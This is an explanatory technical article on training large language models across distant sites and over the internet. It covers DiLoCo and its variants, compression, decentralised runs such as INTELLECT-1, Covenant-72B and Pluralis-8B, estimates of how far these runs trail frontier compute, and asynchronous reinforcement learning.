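Epoch AI's design needs most of its fibre because the model is so large. A run the size of Llama 3 would need far less. Its gradient has 405 billion numbers, or 13 terabits at 32 bits each. With two sites, each would have to send the other that amount at every step. A single pair of fibres with 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s could carry it in a quarter of a second. Two crossings of a 1,000 km route would add 10 milliseconds. The exchange would take about 4 percent of a six-second step, even if none of it overlapped with computation (calculated).

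At Epoch AI's prices, laying a new 1,000 km line would cost a little over $50 million, about a tenth of what 16,384 H100s cost. Leasing existing fibre might be cheaper, and Microsoft has reused cables it bought years ago.

The sites would not have to be large, because the number of sites hardly affects the traffic on each link. If ten sites shared the Llama 3 run equally, each would have about 1,640 chips and draw 2.3 MW, but each would need high-capacity fibre connections to its neighbours. The companies described above all used large facilities because they wanted more computing power than one building or region could supply. Epoch AI considered spreading its much larger run over more than 1,000 sites, but concluded that this would require different methods and bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

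Without dedicated fibre, even a 10 Gbit/s business internet line would take about 22 minutes to send the Llama 3 gradient once, more than 200 times as long as a step. Epoch AI calculates that such a line could handle a model of at most 560 million weights if each exchange had to finish within a second. Training a large model over such lines requires sending less data or exchanging it less often. Meta has avoided methods that change the mathematics of training because they could complicate its model developers' work.

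## Training with infrequent synchronisation

Sites joined only by ordinary internet lines can each train their own copy of the model for many steps before merging the copies. This idea, known as local SGD, is decades old and has been used to train models on phones without collecting the owners' data. The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

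### Local steps and a shared update

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trains each replica with an inner optimiser and updates the weights that all replicas share with an outer optimiser. The *k* replicas start each round with the same weights θ.

1. Each replica *i* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, using a variant of Adam, and ends with its own weights θᵢ.
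2. It calculates how far its weights have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
3. The replicas average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
4. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All replicas start the next round from the new weights.

The replicas communicate only in step 3. The outer optimiser keeps a running total *m* of past differences, called momentum, and updates it and the weights with

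*m* ← μ*m* + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μ*m*).

Douillard and colleagues set μ to 0.9 and η to 0.7. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the result would be the average of the replicas' weights, as in older methods.

For example, if two replicas move a weight from 1.00 to 0.90 and 0.94, the average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. The first DiLoCo update gives 1 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.89, which is further than either replica went. If every later round produced the same difference, the updates would grow to seven times that difference. Momentum therefore strengthens changes that recur from round to round, while changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

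In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights, each taking 500 local steps per round. The table gives perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Computation and time are relative to the first row.

| Method | Computation | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1 | 1 | none | 16.23 |
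| Data parallelism, eight times the batch | 8 | 1 | every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8 | 1 | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times the steps | 8 | 8 | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism with the same computation and a five-hundredth of the exchanges. But the last row of the table shows that the same computation and data could have produced a better model. The paper's explanation is that DiLoCo's shared updates effectively use too large a batch.

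The method tolerated infrequent exchanges and lost updates. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. Randomly discarding half of the replicas' updates raised it by at most 2.1 percent. Using more than eight replicas brought little further improvement.

### Average and peak traffic

A DiLoCo exchange transfers as much data as one in data parallelism but happens only once every *H* steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Peak traffic does not fall, because the replicas stop training during the exchange and need a fast link to keep the wait short.

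Suppose two sites trained Llama 3 this way, with six-second steps and 500 steps per round. They would train for 50 minutes and then exchange 13 terabits, which averages 4.3 Gbit/s over the 50 minutes. A 10 Gbit/s line has more than twice that capacity, but the chips would still be idle during the exchange, for 22 minutes in every 72. Cutting the wait to two and a half minutes would require an 86 Gbit/s line, which would be unused about 95 percent of the time (calculated).

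In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronise the fragments at different times. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the replicas exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges. The total traffic stays the same, but the largest single transfer shrinks to the size of one fragment.

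The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, each replica has changed its own version, so it mixes the two:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version.

With α = 0 the replica discards its own recent changes to the fragment, and with α = 1 it ignores the other replicas. The shared version is also slightly out of date, so the transfer cannot take too long. According to *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), delays of up to five steps caused almost no harm.

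In the Llama 3 example, fragments of three layers would contain about 9.6 billion weights each, and the sites would exchange one fragment every 71 seconds. If they also compressed each number to 4 bits, a 10 Gbit/s line would carry a fragment in four seconds, which is less than the duration of one step (calculated).

The Streaming DiLoCo paper simulated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights. To keep chips calculating 95 percent of the time, data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively, while Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s at all three sizes. The required bandwidth hardly grows with model size because larger models also take longer to compute each step. The simulation ignored links inside each site, and the real training experiments went up to only 4 billion weights, normally with two replicas.

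Several newer variants also try to reduce waiting. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues keep two versions of the shared weights and train one while the differences for the other are in transit, so no update is out of date when the replicas apply it. They tested this with up to 500 million weights and 16 replicas. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the exact averaging with averaging between random pairs of replicas. Each round of pairing roughly halves the squared distance between the replicas' weights and their overall average, and a failed connection affects only one pair. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the number of local steps during the run instead of fixing it in advance.

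### Compression and error feedback

Replicas can also send less data in each exchange. Quantisation uses fewer bits per number, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection.

Streaming DiLoCo compresses each difference to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This rounds each difference to plus or minus a power of two. The receiving replica adds the rounded values in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps the sum stable.

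Rounding can lose small changes altogether. Epoch AI describes a common remedy called error feedback, in which each replica stores the part of an update that it did not send and adds it to the next one. If *C* stands for compression and *e* for the stored error, the replica sends *C*(Δ + *e*) and then sets

*e* ← Δ + *e* − *C*(Δ + *e*).

Suppose a weight should change by 0.4 in every round, but the replica can send only whole numbers. Without error feedback, it would send 0 every time and the weight would never change. With error feedback, it sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 over five rounds, so some of the change arrives late but the total is correct at 2. Error feedback uses more memory because the replica has to store one more number per weight.

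### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original and streaming versions of DiLoCo, every replica has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team in April 2026, removes this restriction and replaces the direct exchange between replicas with a central synchroniser. The synchroniser is a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights and the outer optimiser's momentum.

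The team divides the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size, and the synchroniser updates one at each step. It collects the fragment from the replicas that are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back about two steps later. Each replica then replaces its own version with the merged one. A single replica is enough for an update, but the synchroniser waits briefly for others if there is time. A replica that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from a healthy one before it rejoins.

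Replicas may run at different speeds, so the synchroniser weights each contribution by

tokens × (tokens / steps),

counting from the replica's last update of that fragment. A replica that processed half as many tokens in half as many steps gets half the weight. If it needed the same number of steps as the others, it gets a quarter.

The synchroniser also corrects for the shortening that averaging causes. The replicas' differences are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of eight is only about 35 percent as long as each one. For most of the model, the team restores the length by averaging lengths and directions separately. With 16 replicas, this raised a 2-billion-weight model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

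In a test that mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, waiting for all eight replicas kept the chips usefully busy 84 percent of the time and gave an average vision score of 37.6. Accepting updates from whichever replica was ready raised the useful time to 100 percent but lowered the score to 25.7. With the brief wait for other replicas, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds overall. With eight replicas, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of the available chip time on useful training. Data parallelism reached 58 percent, even with software that lets a run continue on fewer chips after a fault. Google's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the result for data parallelism without that software.

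The simulated chips fail about six times as often as Meta's, which averaged almost six years between unexpected interruptions. A cluster of 1.2 million of Meta's chips would therefore fail about as often as one of 200,000 simulated chips. The simulations closest to 200,000 chips used 150,000 and 300,000. With 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo achieved 98 percent and data parallelism 88 percent. With 300,000, they achieved 96 and 80 percent. The advantage is still substantial, but it matters most for clusters far larger than those in use today.

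To compare model quality, the team trained models of three sizes with both methods, using eight replicas for Decoupled DiLoCo. They averaged the scores over seven text and seven vision benchmarks.

| Weights | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
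| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Text scores are practically equal for the two methods. Decoupled DiLoCo scores slightly lower on vision at every model size, but it scored higher, at 52.1 compared with 50.6, when the team trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data. Mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active weights performed about as well with either method.

These models are small by frontier standards. The largest benchmarked run, which trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's total (calculated).

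The team also tested how far it could compress the differences, using a 2-billion-weight model and simulated failures. Compared with 16 bits, sending 4 bits per number raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but the average vision score fell from 36.6 to 34.4, mostly because of one benchmark. The loss rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and 83 percent at 1 bit, which the team considered unacceptable. The team suggests that more advanced compression might do better.

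A table in the paper's appendix gives the simulated bandwidth, in Gbit/s, required to keep the chips calculating 95 percent of the time when training the 5-billion-weight model.

| Step time | Data centres | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 second | 8 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
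| 5 seconds | 8 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs about a sixtieth of the bandwidth, and at 4 bits less than a two-hundredth. The true requirement may be somewhat higher. With two data centres, each has to receive a 24th of 5 billion 16-bit numbers at every step, or 3.3 gigabits, so one-second steps would need at least 3.3 Gbit/s (calculated) instead of the simulated 1.9. The simulation may count the bandwidth for each fragment separately, although two are in transit at once. The saving would still be large if the figures were doubled.

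The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model using eight replicas in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard puts the bandwidth between them at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Steps took about as long as they did with all replicas in one data centre, because each exchange fitted within the time of a single step. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

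The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because the test used only the minimum bandwidth available, and a serious large-scale project would arrange more in advance. NVIDIA lost only two percentage points of utilisation when it ran data parallelism between Chicago and Virginia. The American run is better evidence that DiLoCo works over modest connections than that data parallelism fails over long distances.

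### The cost in computation

Training methods with equal benchmark scores can still differ moderately in efficiency. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule, a method that wastes a third of its computation has a training loss only about 2 percent higher. Benchmark averages may be too noisy to show so small a difference. In Google's failure tests, for example, the data-parallel models' average vision scores varied between 58.5 and 59.4.

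The most systematic study of these efficiency losses is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI concludes from its results that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as centralised training.

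Epoch AI's extrapolation appears to assume that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. The penalty for *N* replicas is then about *N*^0.195, or 2.3 for 64 replicas, 2.6 for 128 and 6 for 10,000 (calculated). Epoch AI calls the figure for 10,000 naive.

Newer results suggest that both the method and the extrapolation can be improved. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports training small models on up to 128 replicas, with the same total computation in every run and 30 local steps per round. It also tests a new variant, IsoLoCo, which breaks the averaged difference for each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that a few strong ones cannot dominate. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how much higher the loss was than with data parallelism.

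| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million weights | IsoLoCo, 178 million weights | DiLoCo, 512 million weights | IsoLoCo, 512 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 16.5% | 9.7% | not tested successfully | not tested successfully |

These percentages correspond to large amounts of computation. The 512-million-weight model took about eight times as much computation as the smaller one, and its data-parallel loss was 8.6 percent lower. At that rate, offsetting DiLoCo's penalty with eight replicas would take about 1.7 times the computation, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5. With 128 replicas, it would take roughly 20 to 40 times, depending on the scaling rule, far above the 2.6 that the extrapolation gives. IsoLoCo reduces this to between 6 and 9 times.

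Such small models probably exaggerate the problem. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed batch of 524,000 tokens among the replicas, so with 128 replicas, each processed only two short sequences per step. A frontier run has a much larger batch to divide. The table also shows that the penalty shrank as the models grew.

Longer rounds also increase the loss. With eight replicas, going from 30 to 240 local steps per round raised DiLoCo's loss by 2 percent and IsoLoCo's by 3.5 percent, which removed most of IsoLoCo's advantage. Google's team used only 24 steps per round for Decoupled DiLoCo, so its benchmark results are not evidence that rounds of 500 steps would work as well.

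A run split between eight large sites would therefore probably lose little quality, or could make up the loss with about 50% more computation. For thousands of replicas, the estimate of six times the computation is little more than a guess, and the tests with 128 small replicas suggest it could be too low.

### The smallest cluster that holds a replica

DiLoCo and the variants described here do not reduce the size of a replica. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights needs 10.7 TB of memory for training, before counting activations. That would fill about 134 chips with 80 GB each (arithmetic), or at least 17 eight-chip servers per site. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so 84 of them would hold the same 10.7 TB.

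DiLoCo needs extra memory for the shared weights and the outer momentum. At 4 bytes per value, this adds 5.4 TB for a model of this size. Sites can keep these values in the servers' ordinary memory and load each fragment when it is due to be synchronised. The Streaming DiLoCo paper calculates that this limits the extra chip memory to 2 percent for a model with 100 billion weights.

At the per-chip speed of DeepSeek's own run, a single cluster of 17 servers, with 136 chips, would take more than two years to pretrain V3. Eight such clusters would take about 100 days, or 150 days if DiLoCo required 1.5 times the computation. Each cluster would draw about 190 kW at 1.4 kW per chip. These figures assume that the small clusters would be as efficient as DeepSeek's and would have enough memory for activations, so real ones would probably have to be larger.

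The clusters would need only modest bandwidth between them. With 4-bit compression and an exchange every 24 steps, each cluster would receive about 5 Gbit/s on average (calculated). A single H800's network connection inside the cluster is about 80 times as fast as the line that all 136 chips would share.

DiLoCo cannot reduce the bandwidth needed inside a cluster, because a chip that holds only part of the model cannot finish a step without results from the other chips. A site with fewer than 17 well-connected servers could help train a model of this size only if the replica were split over slow links, which a few groups have tried with much smaller models.

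## Pretraining runs carried out over the internet

Several start-ups have used infrequent synchronisation and related methods to train language models on computers connected over the internet. The largest of these models has 72 billion weights. Some participants lent servers with eight data-centre chips, and others lent a single gaming GPU.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware at any one time | Links (Gbit/s) | Time spent computing | MMLU score (centrally trained model) |
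|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 0.5 to 4 | 83–96% | 32.7 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | — | — | — | 24.2 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) |
| Protocol Models, 2025 | 8 billion | speed test | — | 64 small data-centre GPUs in four regions | 0.06 to 0.35 | same speed as in one region | — |
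| Covenant-72B, early 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 participants, mostly with eight B200s each | 0.5 down, 0.11 up | 94.5% | 67.1 (K2: 65.5) |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 contributors' GPUs and 44 company machines | at least 0.2 | 54% | — |

Developers reported most of these figures for their own runs. The MMLU scores and the figures for Consilience come from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. They tested all the models the same way, but they also developed Covenant-72B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The FLOP totals assume 6 operations per weight per token, except for the Pluralis-8B total, which its developers measured.

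### Runs in which every participant holds the whole model

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on servers from 30 providers. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how each server held a full copy of the model and trained it independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before the servers exchanged their changes to the weights as 8-bit numbers. The exchange took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States and nearly eight when they were on three continents.

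Connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the ring of servers to make its slowest link as fast as possible. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. Losing one server at a time caused little trouble, but when four of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to a checkpoint.

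INTELLECT-1 was a fairly weak model. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, used about 40 percent more computation in training and scored nine points higher on MMLU. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 was roughly level with the original LLaMA-7B, ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others. The training data also differed, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the gap came from training over the internet.

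Consilience 40B, by Nous Research, did worse, scoring no better than guessing on MMLU despite using more than three times the computation of LLaMA-2-7B. This is not a final result, because Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run of an ongoing project. But it shows that FLOP alone is a poor measure of what these projects have achieved.

Covenant-72B is much stronger. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. A program called a validator checked whether each participant's update reduced the loss on small samples of text and selected up to 20 updates per round, with an average of 17. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Each round consisted of 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, and a 70-second exchange.

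The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. Each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at 14 bits apiece including their positions, which comes to about 16 Gbit. It also had to download that amount from each of the 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Links about eight times as fast would fit the reported time, so "megabits" in the paper may be an error for "megabytes". If the stated speeds are right, the chips could have been computing for only about two-thirds of the time.

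Covenant-72B's closest centrally trained counterpart is K2, a model with 65 billion weights that took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU and slightly lower (80.6 against 82.9) on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text. LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 on MMLU and 84.3 on HellaSwag. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the models' data and training recipes differ. Still, the comparison is the best evidence so far that a model trained over the internet can be about as good as one trained centrally with a similar amount of computation, at least by the standards of 2023 and 2024.

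At 16 bytes per weight, a replica of Covenant-72B needs 1.15 TB of memory, most of what a server with eight B200s has. Participants with one such server each could train a much larger model only by splitting it across their servers.

### Splitting a model over slow links

Pipeline parallelism is the most practical way to do this, because each stage only has to send one list of numbers per token to the next. It also becomes easier as models get wider. A layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, so a stage with *L* layers performs about 24*Ld*² operations per token on the way forward but sends only *d* numbers. It therefore performs

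24 × *L* × *d* operations per number sent.

Doubling the width of a model's layers quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the traffic, so a chip of the same speed needs half the bandwidth. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls this the square-cube law and reports that some larger models can train at full efficiency with only hundreds of Mbit/s. Wider layers also help tensor parallelism, but at 500 Mbit/s it would be practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, four times the width of those in Llama 3 405B.

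The square-cube law does not help enough for models of moderate size. Pluralis-8B has a width of 5,120, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number requires sending 671 Mbit across every stage boundary. That would take 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, while a typical contributor's GPU finished its calculation in less than 0.3 seconds.

Compressing this traffic is harder than compressing gradients, because any error goes into the next layer's calculation and can grow from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model failed to learn properly when standard methods, such as sending only the largest numbers, were used at high compression. The paper's own method, part of what the start-up Pluralis calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its output is easy to compress.

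Each layer in a Transformer adds its result to a running list of *d* numbers for every token. The method forces all layers to build their results from the same *k* fixed patterns, with *k* = 40 and *d* = 4,096 in the main tests. The sender then only has to say how much of each pattern the list contains:

sent = (*X* − *E*)*U*

*X* = sent × *U*ᵀ + *E*.

*X* is the full list, *E* is a starting value for the token that both sides can look up, and *U* is the shared table of patterns. The receiver recovers *X* exactly from about a hundredth of the data. The method restricts what the layers can learn, though this may not make the model worse. A model with 640 million weights, trained on 12 billion tokens, did slightly better with the restriction than without it (a perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61).

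In the test with an 8-billion-parameter model, GPUs spread across North America, Europe and Asia used compression to train as fast as the same number in one region. Without it, they were 13 times slower.

Pluralis then opened a run to the public, which *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes. The company split the model into seven stages and let contributors join only the middle five, so no contributor ever held the whole model. Every stage had several replicas, and a coordinating program sent each sequence to an available GPU in each stage, skipping any that had dropped out. Replicas of a stage averaged 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps. Over 40 days, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

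The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as an H100 cluster training a similar model. A reference run on a dedicated cluster, using the same compression and averaging, had a slightly lower loss, but it covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that using unreliable machines raised the loss only slightly. It does not show that the model is as good as a conventionally trained one of the same cost.

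The run also depended heavily on Pluralis, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not truly decentralised. The company ran the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of total computing power (calculated), and only its machines did the averaging. Many contributors were probably not using home computers, since the median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will need less bandwidth per operation and be less sensitive to latency because of the square-cube law. But wider layers take up more memory, so contributors with small GPUs can each hold fewer of them. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers of about 3.2 billion weights each and might need around a hundred stages. Every sequence would have to travel through all of them and back, and Pluralis-8B, with seven stages, provides little evidence of how well that would work.

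### Epoch AI's estimate of the gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold every year and would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024), though Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

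Bandwidth is not the main obstacle in this assessment. INTELLECT-1 used only two techniques to reduce its bandwidth use, local steps and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each would allow a model eight times as large. Such a model would also need about eight times as many tokens, so the run could use 64 times the computation. Overlapping the exchanges with training would allow another fourfold increase in computation. Together, these changes would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (calculated), if the techniques work in combination and at that scale.

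Growth of 20-fold a year for five years would make the largest run 3.2 million times bigger. To judge whether the networks could gather enough chips for that, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware other decentralised projects have attracted.

Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers for protein simulations, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that sustained this for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3. This comparison favors the volunteer network, because the peak was temporary and protein simulations need far less communication than training.

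Bitcoin pays its participants and has attracted much more hardware. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment and infrastructure at about $30 billion. The same money could build an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The mining chips themselves cannot train neural networks.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and carry out runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. It expects this to allow three to six more years of rapid growth, but at 20 times a year, runs would grow 5,000-fold in less than three years (calculated). Frontier runs, growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in little more than a year, so even a network on Bitcoin's scale would be far behind by 2030.

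The networks may also be further behind frontier data centres than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI puts the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, a 300th of a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold. The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's own estimate that matching Folding@home would take a 30-fold expansion.

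### Why Pluralis expects to catch up

Alexander Long of Pluralis has argued that decentralised networks could become larger than any company's. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he says that slow links are a solvable engineering problem and that a gaming GPU can hold most individual layers of even large models. He also expects savings from cheap local electricity and from not needing data-centre cooling. In his view, though, model quality matters more than training cost, because users will move to the best model. If more computation keeps producing better models, the largest network will win even if it is inefficient.

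Long also uses Bitcoin to argue that such a network is possible, but he measures Bitcoin's size by its power draw. Miners drew an average of about 17 GW in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 GW.

Long's argument about slow links has held up fairly well, at least for models with 8 billion weights. His argument about size is much weaker, because mining equipment is cheap for the power it uses. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, so 17 GW would cost around $500 billion. The companies have also grown, and Colossus 2 alone has more than five times the power in Long's figure for Meta.

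Incentives also differ. Bitcoin miners earn coins they can sell immediately, while a share in a model is worth something only if the model turns out well. Pluralis hopes to solve this by making it impossible to extract the full weights from the network, so that contributors can own the model jointly and share the income from it.

### The gap after the 2026 runs

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, so the gap to that model is still roughly what Epoch AI reported. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, the gap to the newest ones is closer to 5,000-fold. If 20-fold growth had continued from Consilience, a 2026 run would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and Pluralis-8B used only half as much as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024. A larger run may be under way, but these two runs suggest that growth has slowed.

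Pluralis-8B had enough volunteers to run at a larger scale. Of 612 machines or networks that asked to join (counted by internet address), only 208 ever got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis capped contributors at about 60 at a time and decided against adding machines to the busiest stage because more replicas would have been more likely to drift apart. But even accepting all 612 at once would have raised the run's rated computing power only from the equivalent of 40 H100s to perhaps 200 or 250 (calculated).

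## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning need less communication

Pretraining over the internet is hard because every participant has to help update the same weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the machines only generate text. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach models to reason, write code and use tools.

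| Stage | What the machines send | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradients for all weights | Every step, or every few hundred steps with DiLoCo |
| Supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) | Gradients for all weights | The same, but for a much shorter run |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | New weights in, text out | Once per round |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | Gradients for all weights | Every update |
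| Generating synthetic training data | Text out | Whenever convenient |

### One round of reinforcement learning

In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example 16. Each answer is called a rollout, and so is a sequence of actions if the model uses tools. A program scores the rollouts, perhaps by running tests on the code they contain. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

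advantage = its score − the group's average score.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, and the update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A small group of chips, called the trainer, calculates the gradients and updates the weights. These chips need fast links to each other, as in pretraining. The machines that generate rollouts need only a recent copy of the weights and a supply of problems, and they don't have to communicate with each other.

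*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to compare the traffic in both directions. The model has 32 billion weights, stored in a 62 GB file, and each round used 4,096 rollouts. If every rollout were 10,000 tokens long and each token took 4 bytes, the text would total 164 MB, less than 1/300 the size of the weights. With 100 participants, each would download 62 GB and upload 1.6 MB (calculated).

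The trainer made eight updates per round. With plain data parallelism, each participant would have sent 128 GB of gradients and received the same amount at every update, or about a terabyte in each direction per round. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces uploads more than downloads, which helps because uploads are slower on many household connections. The downloads are still large, but everyone receives the same file, so relay servers can distribute it.

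### Working with slightly old weights

If the rollout machines waited for new weights before each round, they would be idle during the update and the download. In asynchronous training, they keep generating with the weights they have, so the trainer uses rollouts from an earlier version of the model.

INTELLECT-2 used rollouts that were at least two steps old (a step here is a whole round). New weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the participants, at about 590 Mbit/s. In the main experiment, collecting enough checked rollouts for a batch then took 29 minutes, so the whole cycle lasted 43 minutes. The trainer needed 21 minutes per step and had two earlier batches to process in the meantime, so it hardly had to wait. With rollouts only one step old, it would have been idle about half the time (calculated).

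Old rollouts can mislead the trainer, because the current model might no longer write the same text. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. Developers can also correct for age. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, multiply each token's contribution by

probability under the trainer's weights / probability when the token was written,

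and ignore the token if this ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. They needed the correction even for fresh rollouts, because the software for training and the software for generating text can give noticeably different probabilities from identical weights. Without it, runs could crash after several days.

### INTELLECT-2 and its successor

Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2 in 2025 with a trusted training cluster and rollout machines that anyone could contribute. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800. Generating text takes about 2 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 16 for training. A participant therefore needed roughly 64 GB plus some working memory, which one H100 or three RTX 5090 gaming cards could provide.

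Since Prime Intellect could not trust the participants, it had each machine submit a compact record of its calculations. Validators recalculated a sample to check that the machine had used the right model. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because validators could process all the tokens of a finished text at once. An owner who controlled all the machines could skip this step.

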